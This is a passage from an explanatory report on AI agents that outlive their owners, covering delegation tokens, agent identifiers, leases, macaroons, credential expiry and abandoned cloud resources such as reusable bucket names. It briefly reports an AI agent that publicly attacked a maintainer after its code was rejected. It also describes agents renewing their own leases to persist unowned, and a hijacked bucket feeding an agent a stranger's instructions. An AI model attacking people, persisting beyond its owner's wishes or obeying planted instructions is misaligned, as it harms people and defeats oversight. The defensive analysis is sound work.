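VERA, another design in the access-control survey, treats authorisations as a network in which an administrator can remove a single link. If Alice and her colleague Bob both authorised the sub-agent, Bob could still use the sub-agent after Alice's link was removed. This is useful for a shared agent, but somebody still has to separate Bob's jobs from those that only Alice wanted.

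*Provable Authority* goes further and requires a check of the company's current record of permissions each time another system relies on an agent's authority. The agent would lose Alice's authority at its next action, as long as someone had recorded her departure. The supplier would need current information from the buyer for every action, and a rule for when the buyer's systems are down.

### Identifiers for agents

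Tokens usually last minutes or hours, so tracing an agent months later requires a more permanent record. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as one chat session, with information that anyone dealing with the instance could look up. The paper compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also gives access to information about other aircraft of the same type.

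*AICID* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record contains at least the identifier, the agent's name and type, the underlying model and version, the linked human operator, and references to the agent's work. A journal could look up the record when it receives a manuscript and store the identifier with the article. The identifier stays the same if the operator changes, so the record will lead to the wrong person unless somebody updates the operator's entry.

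### Standards in late 2026

Companies can already use token exchange, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, before the current generation of AI agents. Most of the work on extending it to long chains of agents is unfinished. For example, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents and the people they act for across several kinds of token.

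NIST is still defining its project. In February, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked how companies might identify agents and what information about them is essential (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to the listing for a November conference talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The listing still referred to a planned project to demonstrate the technology.

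| Work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Published IETF standard, at the "Proposed Standard" stage |
| Signed actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Individual draft from June, due to expire on 17 December unless renewed |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Individual draft from April, with an expiry date of 1 November |
| Authenticated delegation and IDs for AI systems | Research proposals |
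| OpenID Foundation | White paper in October 2025 and reply to NIST in March 2026 |
| NIST agent identity project | Collecting comments before drafting a project description |
| NIST guidelines on protecting tokens | Final since September |

The use cases in South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation white paper, include agents that delegate to other agents, agents that serve several users, and authority that must last while a task runs in the background. Alice's example involves only the simplest version of these, since every agent in it serves one person and hands its work to just one other agent.

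### Matching owners against closed accounts

Companies can already use Microsoft's identity system for agents, Entra Agent ID. Besides a sponsor, an agent can have an owner, who manages it technically. Entra requires a named sponsor to create an agent identity, and Microsoft's Agent 365 console rejects attempts to publish an agent without an owner, according to *Orphaned Agent Detection and Remediation*, a third-party guide for financial firms that its publisher last checked in April 2026. The automatic workflows for departing sponsors were still in preview at that time.

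A company can find agents that have lost their owners by taking the names of each agent's owner, sponsor and builder from its register of agents and searching for them among disabled accounts and on the personnel department's list of leavers. For each match, an administrator gives the agent a new owner, archives it or deletes it.

Microsoft's count of "ownerless" agents is narrower, because it includes only those with no assigned owner. If Alice owned the orchestrator, her name may remain in the owner field after she leaves, in which case the orchestrator will not be counted. The guide lists nine other warning signs, including a sponsor who has left, a builder whose account is disabled, a deleted software environment, broken connections and a long period without activity. Administrators have to collect these from several tools and combine them in one register.

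Microsoft had not announced automatic checks for its US government clouds by April 2026, so the guide prescribes a manual comparison every quarter for financial firms that use those clouds. If an agent's owner leaves the day after a check, the agent could run for three months before the next one.

Even a daily comparison would miss several kinds of orphan. It starts from the register, so it will not find an agent that nobody registered, and the guide recommends separate scans for these. It will also miss an agent whose owner has moved to another department or forgotten about it, because the owner's account is still open. If a team registers an agent under a shared account, that account stays open when individual members leave. When a manager automatically inherits an agent, the records look correct even if the manager does not know what the agent does.

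### How complete ownership records are

The most widely quoted figure on unknown agents comes from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security, a company that sells identity security for AI agents. The Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of organisations had found at least one agent or workflow in the past year that "security or IT did not previously know about". The article does not give the number of respondents.

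This wording covers automated workflows as well as AI agents, and a company that found one forgotten script among 10,000 agents counts the same as one that had missed half of its agents. Companies that search harder will also discover more, so a company with no discoveries may have excellent records or may never have looked.

In the same survey, 68% of organisations said they had high visibility into their agents, and 82% had found something they hadn't known about. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least half of them (68 + 82 − 100 = 50%) belong to both groups. The discoveries were most common in internal automation, AI model platforms, online business software with built-in automation, and developer-created workflows.

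The October 2026 Arrakis report uses records of when Arrakis customers' agents last ran, so it does not depend on companies remembering their agents. Pogorelec quotes Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, as saying that nobody removes unused agents because "in most companies nobody owns it". That is a plausible explanation for the 76% of agents that had not run in 60 days, but the run dates do not show whether an agent had an owner. The report provides better evidence about exposure. It found that 22.9% of the agents had at least one unsecured trigger and 70% connected to a service that Arrakis classed as sensitive, such as cloud storage.

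Vendors produced or helped produce much of this evidence. Token Security took part in the survey, Arrakis studied its own customers, and 1Kosmos and Obsidian Security, which describe how companies overlook a departing employee's agents, also sell security software. These vendors have data that few others can see, and a commercial reason to present it as alarming. The figures are good evidence that incomplete records are common, but not reliable enough to estimate what share of all agents has no owner.

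Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a public case involving agents outside company registers. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found its database exposed and counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. A few people may have registered most of the agents, and registration does not show that an agent was running. Moltbook had records linking agents to people, but outsiders learned the ratio only because the database was exposed.

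In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. The agent had a consistent name and its own account, so Shambaugh could tell which agent had written the post, but he could not look up who ran it. Its operator came forward only later, and anonymously. An identifier like Chan's would have helped him only if it had led to the operator or to someone who could contact the operator.

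### Privacy and mandatory identification

A law could require every agent to carry a link to a named person. The main objection is that this would expose people's private lives as well as misconduct. People use agents to ask about illnesses, look for new jobs and read about politics, and a permanent identifier would let different services combine those activities into a profile. A central register of agents and their owners would also attract thieves, as Moltbook's exposed database suggests. Companies also worry that a full delegation chain would reveal to suppliers which staff and internal systems they use.

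Supporters of identification can reply that someone must be able to find the owner, but not everyone needs to see the name. Jones and colleagues allow a token to represent an anonymous or pseudonymous user. Alice's company could give the supplier an alias and disclose the real name only if a dispute or court order required it. The scheme by Prasad and colleagues can show a recipient the full chain, part of it or only the current actor. But a supplier that sees only the sub-agent cannot apply a rule about which orchestrators it trusts.

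Identification could also apply only to agents that can do substantial harm. Chan and co-authors consider IDs most warranted for agents that could have a large effect on the world, for instance by making financial transactions or contacting real people. By that test, an agent that reads public medical pages would not need an ID, but one that orders laptops would, and one that submits code to a stranger's project probably would too.

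Aliases depend on an issuer that knows the real name, and a person who runs an agent on a home computer may have no such issuer. A website could refuse agents without identification, but it would first have to recognise them, and an agent using a person's login can look like that person. To enforce the rule, the website might have to ask all its visitors to prove they are human, including those who have never used an agent.

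## Time limits and leases

Unlike an ownership record, which helps only if somebody keeps it up to date, a time limit can stop an agent that nobody is keeping track of. Suppose Alice leaves her company and it overlooks one of her agents. If the agent's permission to place orders lasts an hour and only Alice can extend it, the agent loses that permission within an hour of her last extension.

A *time-to-live limit*, or TTL, is a fixed period after which a process, credential or resource expires unless someone renews it. A *lease* is a right to use something that lapses unless its holder renews it in time.

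### The original lease

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the lease for networks in which workstations kept local copies of files from a central server. A copy saved time, but a workstation might go on using it after someone had changed the original. Their example uses a 10-second lease:

1. **Grant.** A workstation fetches a program from the server and receives a lease with it. For 10 seconds, the server will not change the file without the workstation's approval.
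2. **Use.** Five seconds later, the workstation runs the program again from its own copy, without contacting the server.
3. **Renewal.** After 10 seconds, the workstation must check with the server before using its copy again. The server extends the lease and sends a new version if the file has changed.
4. **Lapse.** When someone installs a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If a workstation does not answer, the server waits until that workstation's lease runs out and then makes the change.

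The server never has to determine whether the silent workstation has crashed or lost its connection. If the network breaks, the workstation cannot renew its lease, so it stops using its copy when the term ends, and the server waits only until then. Nelson's expiration method for remote calls relies on time in the same way. A server that crashes and loses its record of leases can wait out the longest term it ever granted before it accepts changes.

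Clock errors are dangerous in one direction. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the server may treat a lease as finished while the workstation is still relying on it. The opposite errors only make the workstation renew earlier than it needs to. The clocks need not show the same time, provided that the server sends the lease as a duration and the clocks drift apart no faster than a known rate. The workstation then shortens the lease to be safe:

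usable term = granted term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

A lease can be short without adding much traffic. Gray and Cheriton used file traffic recorded on V, an experimental operating system, to calculate that a 10-second lease would cut the traffic for checking copies to 10% of its level without leases. The server's total traffic would be only 4.5% higher than if leases never expired. The recording came from a single workstation, so their figures for files that many workstations share are estimates from a model.

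### Limits on processes, credentials and resources

A time limit can apply to a process, a credential or a resource. Stopping a process at its time limit doesn't revoke its keys, and a program can keep running after its credentials expire. A time limit on a resource, such as a rented server or a storage folder, removes the resource no matter who is using it. Deleting a resource is harder to reverse than stopping a process or revoking a credential, so a cloud provider has good reason to give notice first.

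For an agent that orders equipment, the credential matters most, because the agent can place no more orders once the credential expires.

### A child's limit and its parent's

A sub-agent's time limit should never be later than that of the agent that started it. Suppose an orchestrator has three levels of sub-agents below it, and every agent can grant its children fresh 60-minute leases until its own lease expires. After the owner leaves, the orchestrator can run for up to an hour. It can renew its children's leases just before its own expires, so they can run for up to two hours, their children for three and the lowest level for four. If no lease can extend past its parent's, all of them stop within the first hour.

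A *macaroon*, a type of access token that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Macaroons*, enforces this rule with cryptography. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add conditions to it, called caveats, but cannot remove any. The method uses an HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. In the following example, a service issues a token that expires at 15:00, and an orchestrator shortens it to 14:30 for a sub-agent:

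```
signature 0 = HMAC(service's secret key, token identifier)
signature 1 = HMAC(signature 0, "time before 15:00")
signature 2 = HMAC(signature 1, "time before 14:30")
```

The orchestrator keeps signature 1 and gives the sub-agent the identifier, both conditions and signature 2. To remove the 14:30 condition, the sub-agent would need signature 1, which it cannot work out from signature 2. When the sub-agent makes a request, the service recalculates the whole chain from its secret key and checks every condition. The sub-agent could add "time before 16:00", but this would have no effect, because all the conditions must hold and 14:30 is earlier. Madden (2024) describes the same rule for macaroons used with OAuth, where the token expires at the earliest of its original expiry and any that holders have added.

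In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, an online forum holds a token that gives access to a range of stored data until 8 May. The forum gives a user a narrower token that covers one item, works from one network address and expires on 1 May. It does not have to ask the storage service for a new token.

A holder cannot extend a token's lifetime by adding to the token, so when the orchestrator renews its own token, it also has to make new ones for all its sub-agents.

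### How long an orphan survives

Suppose an owner renews an agent's lease at a regular interval *r*, and each renewal makes the lease last for a term *T* from that moment. The owner may leave at any point between two renewals, so on average half an interval has passed since the last one. The agent then outlives its owner by:

average = T − r/2

maximum = T

If an agent runs on a 60-minute lease that its owner renews every 20 minutes, the last renewal happened on average 10 minutes before the owner's departure, so the orphaned agent runs for another 50 minutes on average and 60 at most. If a company instead reviews all its agents every 90 days, the owner leaves on average halfway between two reviews. The orphan then runs for about 45 days, roughly 1,300 times as long, even if the review catches every orphan.

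The main argument for expiry is that it works without anyone noticing that the owner has gone. A lease lapses even when no personnel record changes, as when a company cancels a project or an owner forgets an agent. Expiry also stops unregistered agents, provided that the systems they use accept only expiring credentials.

### Wrongful stops

A lease can also stop an agent whose owner is still there. With a 60-minute lease and a renewal every 20 minutes, the lease ends after three failed attempts in a row. Each agent makes 72 attempts a day. If each attempt fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, then among 100,000 agents the expected number of wrongful stops per day is:

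100,000 × 72 × 0.01³ ≈ 7

Extending the lease to 80 minutes gives each agent a fourth attempt to renew it. Wrongful stops then fall to about one every two weeks, while the average orphan runs for 70 minutes instead of 50.

But renewal failures are rarely independent, because many agents renew through the same server. If that server is down for 40 minutes, every agent still gets at least one attempt while it is up, before its lease expires. A 50-minute outage stops about half the agents, and an hour's outage stops all 100,000, which is as many stops as independent failures would cause in 38 years.

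Amazon's cloud business had a burst of this kind in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, its management software holds a lease on each physical server and checks in every few minutes to renew it. The checks depended on DynamoDB, a database that became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region shortly before midnight, and the leases gradually ran out. When the database returned at 2:25 am, the software had so many leases to re-establish that its attempts timed out before finishing. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 am, after a recovery that took longer than the database outage.

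Customers' programs already running on those servers kept running, because losing a lease only prevented a server from starting new ones. Expired credentials did more damage in Redshift, AWS's data analysis service. Redshift responds to an expired credential by replacing the machine, but AWS could not start new machines reliably, so some customers' systems stayed unavailable until the next day. A company can reduce this kind of damage by having an agent pause and save its work when its lease lapses, and by spreading out renewals after an outage.

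### Who should renew

The 50-minute average applies only if the owner renews the lease. If the agent renews its own, it can outlive its owner indefinitely, however short the term. Its renewals then work as a *heartbeat*, a regular signal that a program is running. A heartbeat helps an administrator find crashed agents, but an orphan can send one as reliably as any other agent. Gray and Cheriton noticed a milder version of the problem, in which a workstation that renews its leases in advance keeps doing so when nobody is using the files.

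Web certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the real site, have the same weakness. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, point out that someone who renews a certificate by hand would probably stop if they planned to sell the web address. Unattended software may keep renewing it, which can leave the seller with a valid certificate for a site that now belongs to someone else.

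Alice's company could link renewal to her instead. A program on her laptop could renew the agent's lease until she hands the laptop back, or the company's login server could renew it while her account is open. Macaroons support this with a condition that requires fresh proof from another service, for example that a user is still logged in. The proof may last only minutes or seconds. Alice doesn't have to do anything, but this method has the same gap as a search for closed accounts. If she forgets the agent, her account stays open and the lease keeps being renewed. The program that renews the lease can also become an orphan.

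A *dead man's switch* acts when a person stops doing something. Some trains, for example, brake if the driver releases a pedal. The equivalent for an agent would stop it unless its owner regularly confirmed that she still wanted it. A legal registry could require a similar check-in from the agents it lists.

| Who renews the lease | What a renewal confirms | Orphans that survive |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent is running | Any that keep running |
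| Software linked to the owner's account | The account is open | Agents whose owner has changed jobs or forgotten them |
| The owner, by a deliberate act | Someone using the owner's access approved it | Agents that people approve without thinking |

Deliberate renewal by a person is the best evidence that someone still wants the agent, but people can't renew it every 20 minutes. If Alice renews her agent every 90 days, just before the deadline, it will outlive her departure by 45 days on average, the same as with a quarterly review. The advantage over a review is that the agent stops if everyone forgets about it, whereas an agent that a review misses keeps running. A useful agent will also stop if its owner is ill or on holiday when the renewal is due, so the company needs a deputy who can renew it.

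More frequent confirmation would stop orphans sooner, but it would also make each confirmation less meaningful. An employee with 20 agents would have to confirm about 80 times a year at 90-day intervals, or 7,300 times a year at daily intervals. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. They recommend limiting each reviewer's load and mixing known errors into the requests to test whether reviewers catch them. A company could test renewals by including an agent whose project it has already cancelled. An owner who writes a script to click "renew" defeats the switch, because the renewals will continue without her.

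A company can combine a short lease with a long one. The login server could renew an agent's one-hour credential automatically, but only while a 90-day approval from the agent's owner is in force. An orphan might still run for up to 90 days. But a thief who copied the credential could use it for at most an hour, and an administrator who found the orphan could stop it within an hour by refusing the next renewal.

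### Who should enforce the limit

The party that controls the resource should enforce the limit, because the agent may fail to. Gray and Cheriton could assume that workstations would obey their leases, but an AI agent may have a slow clock, or an intruder may have changed its code. An instruction to stop at 5 pm could also disappear from its working memory, as Summer Yue's instruction to seek approval did.

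The system that stores the data or accepts the orders should compare the expiry time with its own clock and refuse late requests. Macaroons work this way, so an error in the agent's clock cannot extend its access, though the service's clock still has to be right. If the limit applies to a process, the operating system or platform that runs it is in the best position to kill it.

As with withdrawn permissions, the service has to check the expiry time before each sensitive action, not only when the agent connects.

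On the web, the visitor's browser enforces a certificate's expiry date, so a website cannot exempt itself. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a rule change by the industry body for certificate issuers and browser makers, describes this enforcement as "incredibly reliable" and contrasts it with revocation.

### Expiry and revocation

Revocation can be quicker than expiry. If Alice's manager discovers the agent at 14:05, he can revoke its credential at once, while a lease might run until 15:00. But revocation works only if someone notices the problem, the issuer records the cancellation and the receiving system checks for it.

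On the web, checks for revoked certificates often fail. Ma and colleagues reported in 2023 that Chrome and Edge did not check whether a website's certificate had been revoked, because of concerns about privacy and speed. Firefox and Safari supported checks, but browsers that check often accept a certificate if they get no answer. An attacker who controls the connection can therefore get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the check.

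Ma and colleagues also estimated how much shorter lifetimes would help, using certificates whose keys were held by someone who should no longer have had them, such as a site's former owner. Cutting the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 90 would have reduced the total time these certificates remained usable by about 75%. Up to 56% of the cases involving a change of owner would not have occurred, because the certificate would have expired first. The share would be lower if some of those certificates had been renewed, which automatic renewal makes more likely. For stolen or exposed keys, the share was only 1%, because almost all of them were stolen or exposed within 90 days of issue. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a key, but an owner who learns of the theft still needs revocation to end that use sooner.

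Reid and colleagues also object that short-lived credentials do not suit long-running agents. They are discussing the open internet, where no central provider is in contact with everyone who might check a credential, so nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Decentralised identity systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, and a long-running agent has to keep obtaining new ones.

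For an agent that runs for a month, the number of renewals is probably a smaller problem than keeping an issuer reachable throughout and resuming work after a lapse. Renewing every 20 minutes for 30 days takes 2,160 renewals. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, and three failures in a row stop the agent, the chance that it is stopped during the month is only about 0.2%. A company can provide a reachable issuer and a way to resume work for its own agents, but on the open internet there may be no such issuer.

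### Short lifetimes in practice

Large companies already renew credentials this often for ordinary programs. SPIFFE is a set of open standards for giving each program its own identity, and SPIRE is software that implements them. These credentials last one hour by default, according to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* published by CNCF, an industry foundation for cloud software. SPIRE automatically issues new ones after checking the program and the environment it runs in. Uber, which adopted the system, reported having 4,500 services on hundreds of thousands of machines across four clouds.

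Web certificates are moving in the same direction, though their lifetimes are much longer. The CA/Browser Forum voted in 2025 to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Twenty-five certificate issuers and all four browser makers voted in favour, and five issuers abstained. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, still gives most customers 90-day certificates but will reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028 (Let's Encrypt, *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). Early adopters could choose 45-day certificates from 13 May 2026 (Let's Encrypt, 2026). Any customer can also choose a 160-hour certificate, but Let's Encrypt has no plans to make this the default because not everyone has automated renewal (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*).

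Automation makes these lifetimes practical. Let's Encrypt originally chose 90 days because it was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. In the minutes of a CA/Browser Forum (2025) working group, one participant said that automation fails far less often than people do, though the minutes also include a call to monitor both. A company with dependable automation can therefore renew credentials every hour, but the same automation can also keep an orphan's credentials valid.

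Automatic renewal can still reveal a missing owner if the issuer checks the right facts each time. The new web rules will let an issuer rely on a check of who controls a web address for only 10 days, down from 398. Someone who sells an address just after a check could then hold a valid certificate for at most 57 days (10 + 47), down from 796. For an AI agent, the login server could check at each renewal that the owner still works for the company, has the same role and has approved the agent within the past 90 days. SPIRE checks that the right program is requesting a credential, but not whether anyone still wants that program to run.

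## Abandoned cloud resources and who picks them up

Cloud providers rent out servers, storage and network addresses on demand. An employee can start using one of these in minutes and soon forget it. This leads to two opposite failures. A *forgotten resource* stays on after its owner forgets it, so it keeps costing money and keeps its permissions. A *dangling reference* is left behind when the owner gives up a resource but other systems still use its old name or address. A stranger can then take over that name or address and receive whatever those systems send.

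Suppose Alice's equipment agent keeps its price lists in cloud storage. If she leaves the company and nobody deletes the storage, the company keeps paying for it. If the company deletes the storage while another program still fetches price lists from the old name, the next person to register that name can set the prices that program receives.

Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources 'Janitor Monkey' AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013) quotes a blog post in which Netflix engineers Michael Fu and Cory Bennett give everyday examples of forgotten resources: the servers for a previous version of an application, or a disk that nobody needs any more. These appear on a bill, which gives somebody a reason to ask about them. A dangling reference costs its owner nothing, so when the company gives up the resource, the accounts show only a saving.

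### Addresses that pass to a new customer

The domain name system, or DNS, maps names such as shop.example.com to the numerical IP addresses of servers. If a company shuts down a rented server and leaves the DNS record in place, visitors still go to the old address, which the provider may have assigned to another customer.

In *Cloud Strife*, Borgolte, Fiebig and colleagues measured how often domain names in 2017 still pointed to cloud addresses that customers had released. They collected 130 million domain names that pointed to addresses at AWS, Microsoft Azure and DigitalOcean, and checked every six hours for 60 days whether anything answered at those addresses. They classed 702,180 names, or 0.54%, as pointing to a released address. The figure is an upper bound for their sample, because a firewall can make a working server seem offline. But the sample contained only names that someone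 was still looking up, so the total across the internet could be higher.

Only 17% of the cases involved a name that its owner had abandoned. In 80%, the owner had moved the service to a new address and was late in updating the record, so most of these gaps would close without any cleanup. But even during a short gap, whoever controls the old address can obtain a web certificate for the name, and the certificate stays valid after the owner corrects the record.

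In *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022), Eric Pauley and colleagues studied the traffic sent to reused IP addresses. Over 101 days in 2021, they ran more than 3 million servers in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS assigned the servers 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the available pool, and they received more than 5 million messages from cloud services. Many contained sensitive data such as financial transactions, locations and personal details. The team also found 5,446 domains that a stranger could have exploited, 23 of them among the 1,000 most popular.

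Correcting DNS records would not have stopped all this traffic. Pauley's *Cloud Squatting* explains that other servers may have saved an old address, and that a mobile app may have it written into its code. One financial firm's services sent each other transaction data, some of it to addresses the firm no longer controlled.

### How often attackers use them

These studies counted opportunities for abuse, while *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) looked for actual abuse. The researchers monitored a list of cloud-hosted names that grew from 1.5 million to 3.1 million over three years, and compared regular copies of each site to find suspicious changes. They identified 20,904 takeovers, a third of which lasted more than 65 days. The victims included 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. About three quarters of the abuse was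 search-engine spam, in which an attacker uses a site's good reputation to push other pages up the rankings.

None of the takeovers that Frieß and colleagues found used a recycled IP address. Attackers preferred resources whose names a customer can choose, because providers assign IP addresses from a large pool, so getting a particular one takes more effort. This suggests criminals passed over most of the openings that Borgolte and Pauley measured. However, Frieß and colleagues detected abuse through changes in what a site displayed, so they would probably have missed an attacker who only collected incoming data.

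Taking over an address is still cheap. In November 2026, the security firm Intruder reported in *Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each* that it had gained control of five US Treasury web addresses through reused AWS addresses. *Researchers Took Over Five US Treasury Subdomains for $3 Each* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Intruder made 28 takeovers in a 48-hour sweep. The five Treasury records have since been fixed, and Intruder says it accessed no government data.

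Other recent counts suggest that new dangling references appear at least as fast as owners remove old ones. APNIC's *Unravelling the threat of hosting-based domain takeovers* (2024) describes a scan that confirmed 10,351 vulnerable names under the million most popular domains and found more than 200 new vulnerable domains each week. In *Danglegeddon* (2026), the security firm Silent Push reports 16,000 dangling names across 12,500 domains. The firm chose a sample that included governments and Fortune 500 companies and looked first at Microsoft's cloud, so its ratio of more than one per domain is weak evidence about ordinary websites.

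### The 150 storage buckets

A *bucket* is a named container for files in S3, AWS's storage service. Programs find a bucket by its name, and for most of S3's history anyone could register a name once its owner had deleted the bucket. The security firm watchTowr tested the consequences in *8 Million Requests Later*, published in February 2025. It searched for references to missing buckets that had apparently belonged to governments, large companies, technology firms or major open-source projects. It then registered about 150 of the names for just over $400 in total and logged the requests that other computers sent.

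In two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests. The requests were for software updates, ready-to-run programs, complete virtual machines and templates for setting up cloud accounts. They came from government and military networks, banks, universities and what appeared to be a payment company's card-processing servers.

Some of the references were very old. The project behind Emscripten, a programming tool, removed one bucket from its documentation in March 2015, but computers were still requesting programs from it more than nine years later. Another bucket belonged to Houseparty, a social network that closed in 2021. Nearly 3,000 IP addresses requested its files, which suggests that copies of the app were still running and checking for updates.

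The log doesn't show how many computers a stranger could have taken over by answering the logged requests. Some programs check a digital signature on every update and would have rejected a forged one. More than a million of the requests were for a single type of file that programmers' tools use when assembling software, so the total overstates the variety of systems at risk. And watchTowr had looked for buckets with important former owners, so the average abandoned bucket probably attracts far less traffic. But some of the danger was real, since watchTowr found a public script that downloaded a program from one of the buckets and packaged it for use on other machines without any check.

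Once watchTowr had published its findings, it could not safely give up the bucket names. AWS took over almost all of the buckets and made their names unavailable. watchTowr returned a few to software vendors it already dealt with. For the others, it would have had to confirm that it was dealing with the right person in the right department, not someone who wanted the bucket for an attack.

### Changes to name reuse

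In March 2026, AWS began offering bucket names that can never pass to another customer, announced in *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*. Each name ends with the customer's account number and region, and AWS prevents any other account from using it, even after the customer deletes the bucket. A company can also block its staff from creating buckets without such names.

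The protection is optional. According to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, a new bucket still goes into the shared pool by default, and anyone can reuse its name after deletion. Customers cannot rename existing buckets, so to get the protection they have to create a new bucket and move their files and references to it. AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* recommends waiting until requests to the old bucket fall to zero, then keeping it for a grace period, with 14 days as a reasonable default. It describes keeping the empty bucket indefinitely as the safest course.

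Cloud providers have to reuse IPv4 addresses, the older and still common type of IP address, because they are scarce. This makes them harder to retire than bucket names, which providers can create without limit. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that AWS waits only 30 minutes before reusing an address. The paper proposes assigning addresses in a way that stops an attacker with many accounts from collecting a large number of different addresses. In the paper's simulations, this reduced attackers' success by 83.8% compared with the providers' existing policies. Faisal reports that AWS has no plans to close the gap that Intruder used.

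Customers can reduce the risk themselves. A company can reserve an IP address and keep it until someone deliberately releases it, or use the newer IPv6 addresses, which are so plentiful that a provider never has to reuse one. Most providers also offer alias records, a type of DNS record that disappears when the customer removes the service behind it.

### Finding and removing unused resources

Netflix publicly released Janitor Monkey, its program for cleaning up forgotten resources. Computerworld described its procedure as "mark, notify, delete". Netflix replaced it with *Swabbie*, which also rechecks a resource just before deleting it, in case somebody has started using it. Google Cloud has a comparable tool for projects, which are containers for a customer's resources. It looks for projects with little activity and recommends that someone take them over or shut them down. Customers can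 recover a project for 30 days after shutting it down.

A careful version of the procedure has six steps:

1. Detect disuse, for example by looking for a server with no traffic or a disk with no server attached.
2. Mark the resource and record the date and the reason.
3. Notify the recorded owner and explain how to keep the resource.
4. Wait long enough for the owner to answer.
5. Suspend the resource so that nothing can use it, but keep its contents.
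6. Check again, and delete the resource if nobody has asked for it back.

Whether a cloud resource appears abandoned depends on the test. Frieß and colleagues found that 72% of the cloud-hosted names they studied responded to a ping, a basic network signal, while 89% responded to a request for the actual web page. A cleanup program that relied on pings would have marked many working sites as dead.

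A disk can also be idle but still needed, as can an agent that runs once a quarter. By contrast, thousands of computers were using Houseparty's bucket long after the service had closed. Traffic like that is a strong reason to keep the bucket's name, even though it doesn't justify keeping the service going.

The recorded owner may have left, so the program should not treat silence as consent. Before it suspends anything, it can notify the owner's manager or whoever pays the bill.

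A cleanup can also leave dangling references. If the program deletes an old bucket without finding the systems that still use it, strangers can claim the bucket's name. The company should first remove the references, then wait for cached copies of the old DNS record to expire before releasing the resource. If it follows AWS's advice and keeps an empty bucket to hold the name, it should record why, so that the next cleanup doesn't delete the bucket as unused.

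### The cost of each mistake

A stricter definition of disuse makes a cleanup program less likely to delete resources that people need, but it also leaves more unneeded ones running. Suspending a resource before deleting it makes a mistake easier to reverse, because the people who depend on it notice that it has stopped while someone can still turn it back on.

Suppose a program marks 1,000 disks as unused, but people still need 20 of them. Each disk costs $30 a month. Deleting a needed disk costs $20,000 in lost data and repairs, while suspending one costs $500 in disruption. During a 30-day suspension, users notice that 18 of the 20 are missing and get them back.

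| Policy | Calculation | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 20 × $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Keep everything for a year | 980 × $30 × 12 | $352,800 |
| Suspend for 30 days, then delete | 980 × $30 + 18 × $500 + 2 × $20,000 | $78,400 |

The figures are invented, and the result depends on how much a mistaken deletion costs. If the company could rebuild a deleted disk for $1,000, deleting everything immediately would cost $20,000 and suspending first would cost $40,400. Suspension is therefore most useful for data that nobody can recreate, and may not be worth it for a test server that a script can rebuild in minutes.

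If the two remaining disks hold data for a quarterly report, their users may not notice a 30-day suspension. They would notice a 100-day suspension, but it would add about $69,000 in storage costs. The longer wait adds little security risk if the suspension also cuts off the resource's permissions, because nobody can then misuse them.

### What an agent leaves behind

An AI agent's keys, schedules, stored memory, and email or web address can remain after its process stops. The studies above measured websites, servers and storage, but an agent depends on the same kinds of names and addresses, and someone else can use what it leaves behind in similar ways.

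| What remains | What could happen | How to retire it |
|---|---|---|
| Name or address | A stranger takes it over and receives messages meant for the agent | Remove references to it, then keep the name out of circulation |
| Keys and tokens | Anyone with a copy acts with the agent's permissions | Disable them during suspension, then revoke them |
| Stored memory | A new agent loads outdated instructions, or a stranger reads company data | Restrict access to it and set a deletion date |
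| Schedules and webhooks | An old trigger restarts the agent, or starts a new one under the same name | Disable them before stopping the process, then delete them |

An administrator suspending Alice's equipment agent would first disable its triggers, then stop the process and disable its keys. He would keep its memory and settings during the suspension. If another department turns out to rely on the agent, he can restore it under a new owner. If nobody does, he can tell suppliers to stop sending quotes to the agent's address and then delete the rest.

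An agent with an attentive owner can still be at risk from something another team abandoned. Suppose the equipment agent reads its purchasing rules from a bucket that belongs to the finance department. Finance deletes the bucket, and a stranger registers the name and uploads new rules. The agent now takes its instructions from the stranger, even though its owner, keys and approvals are all in order. AWS offers a safeguard called the bucket owner condition, which lets the agent specify in each request which account should own the bucket. The request fails if the bucket belongs to anyone else.

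## Botnets that continue without their operators

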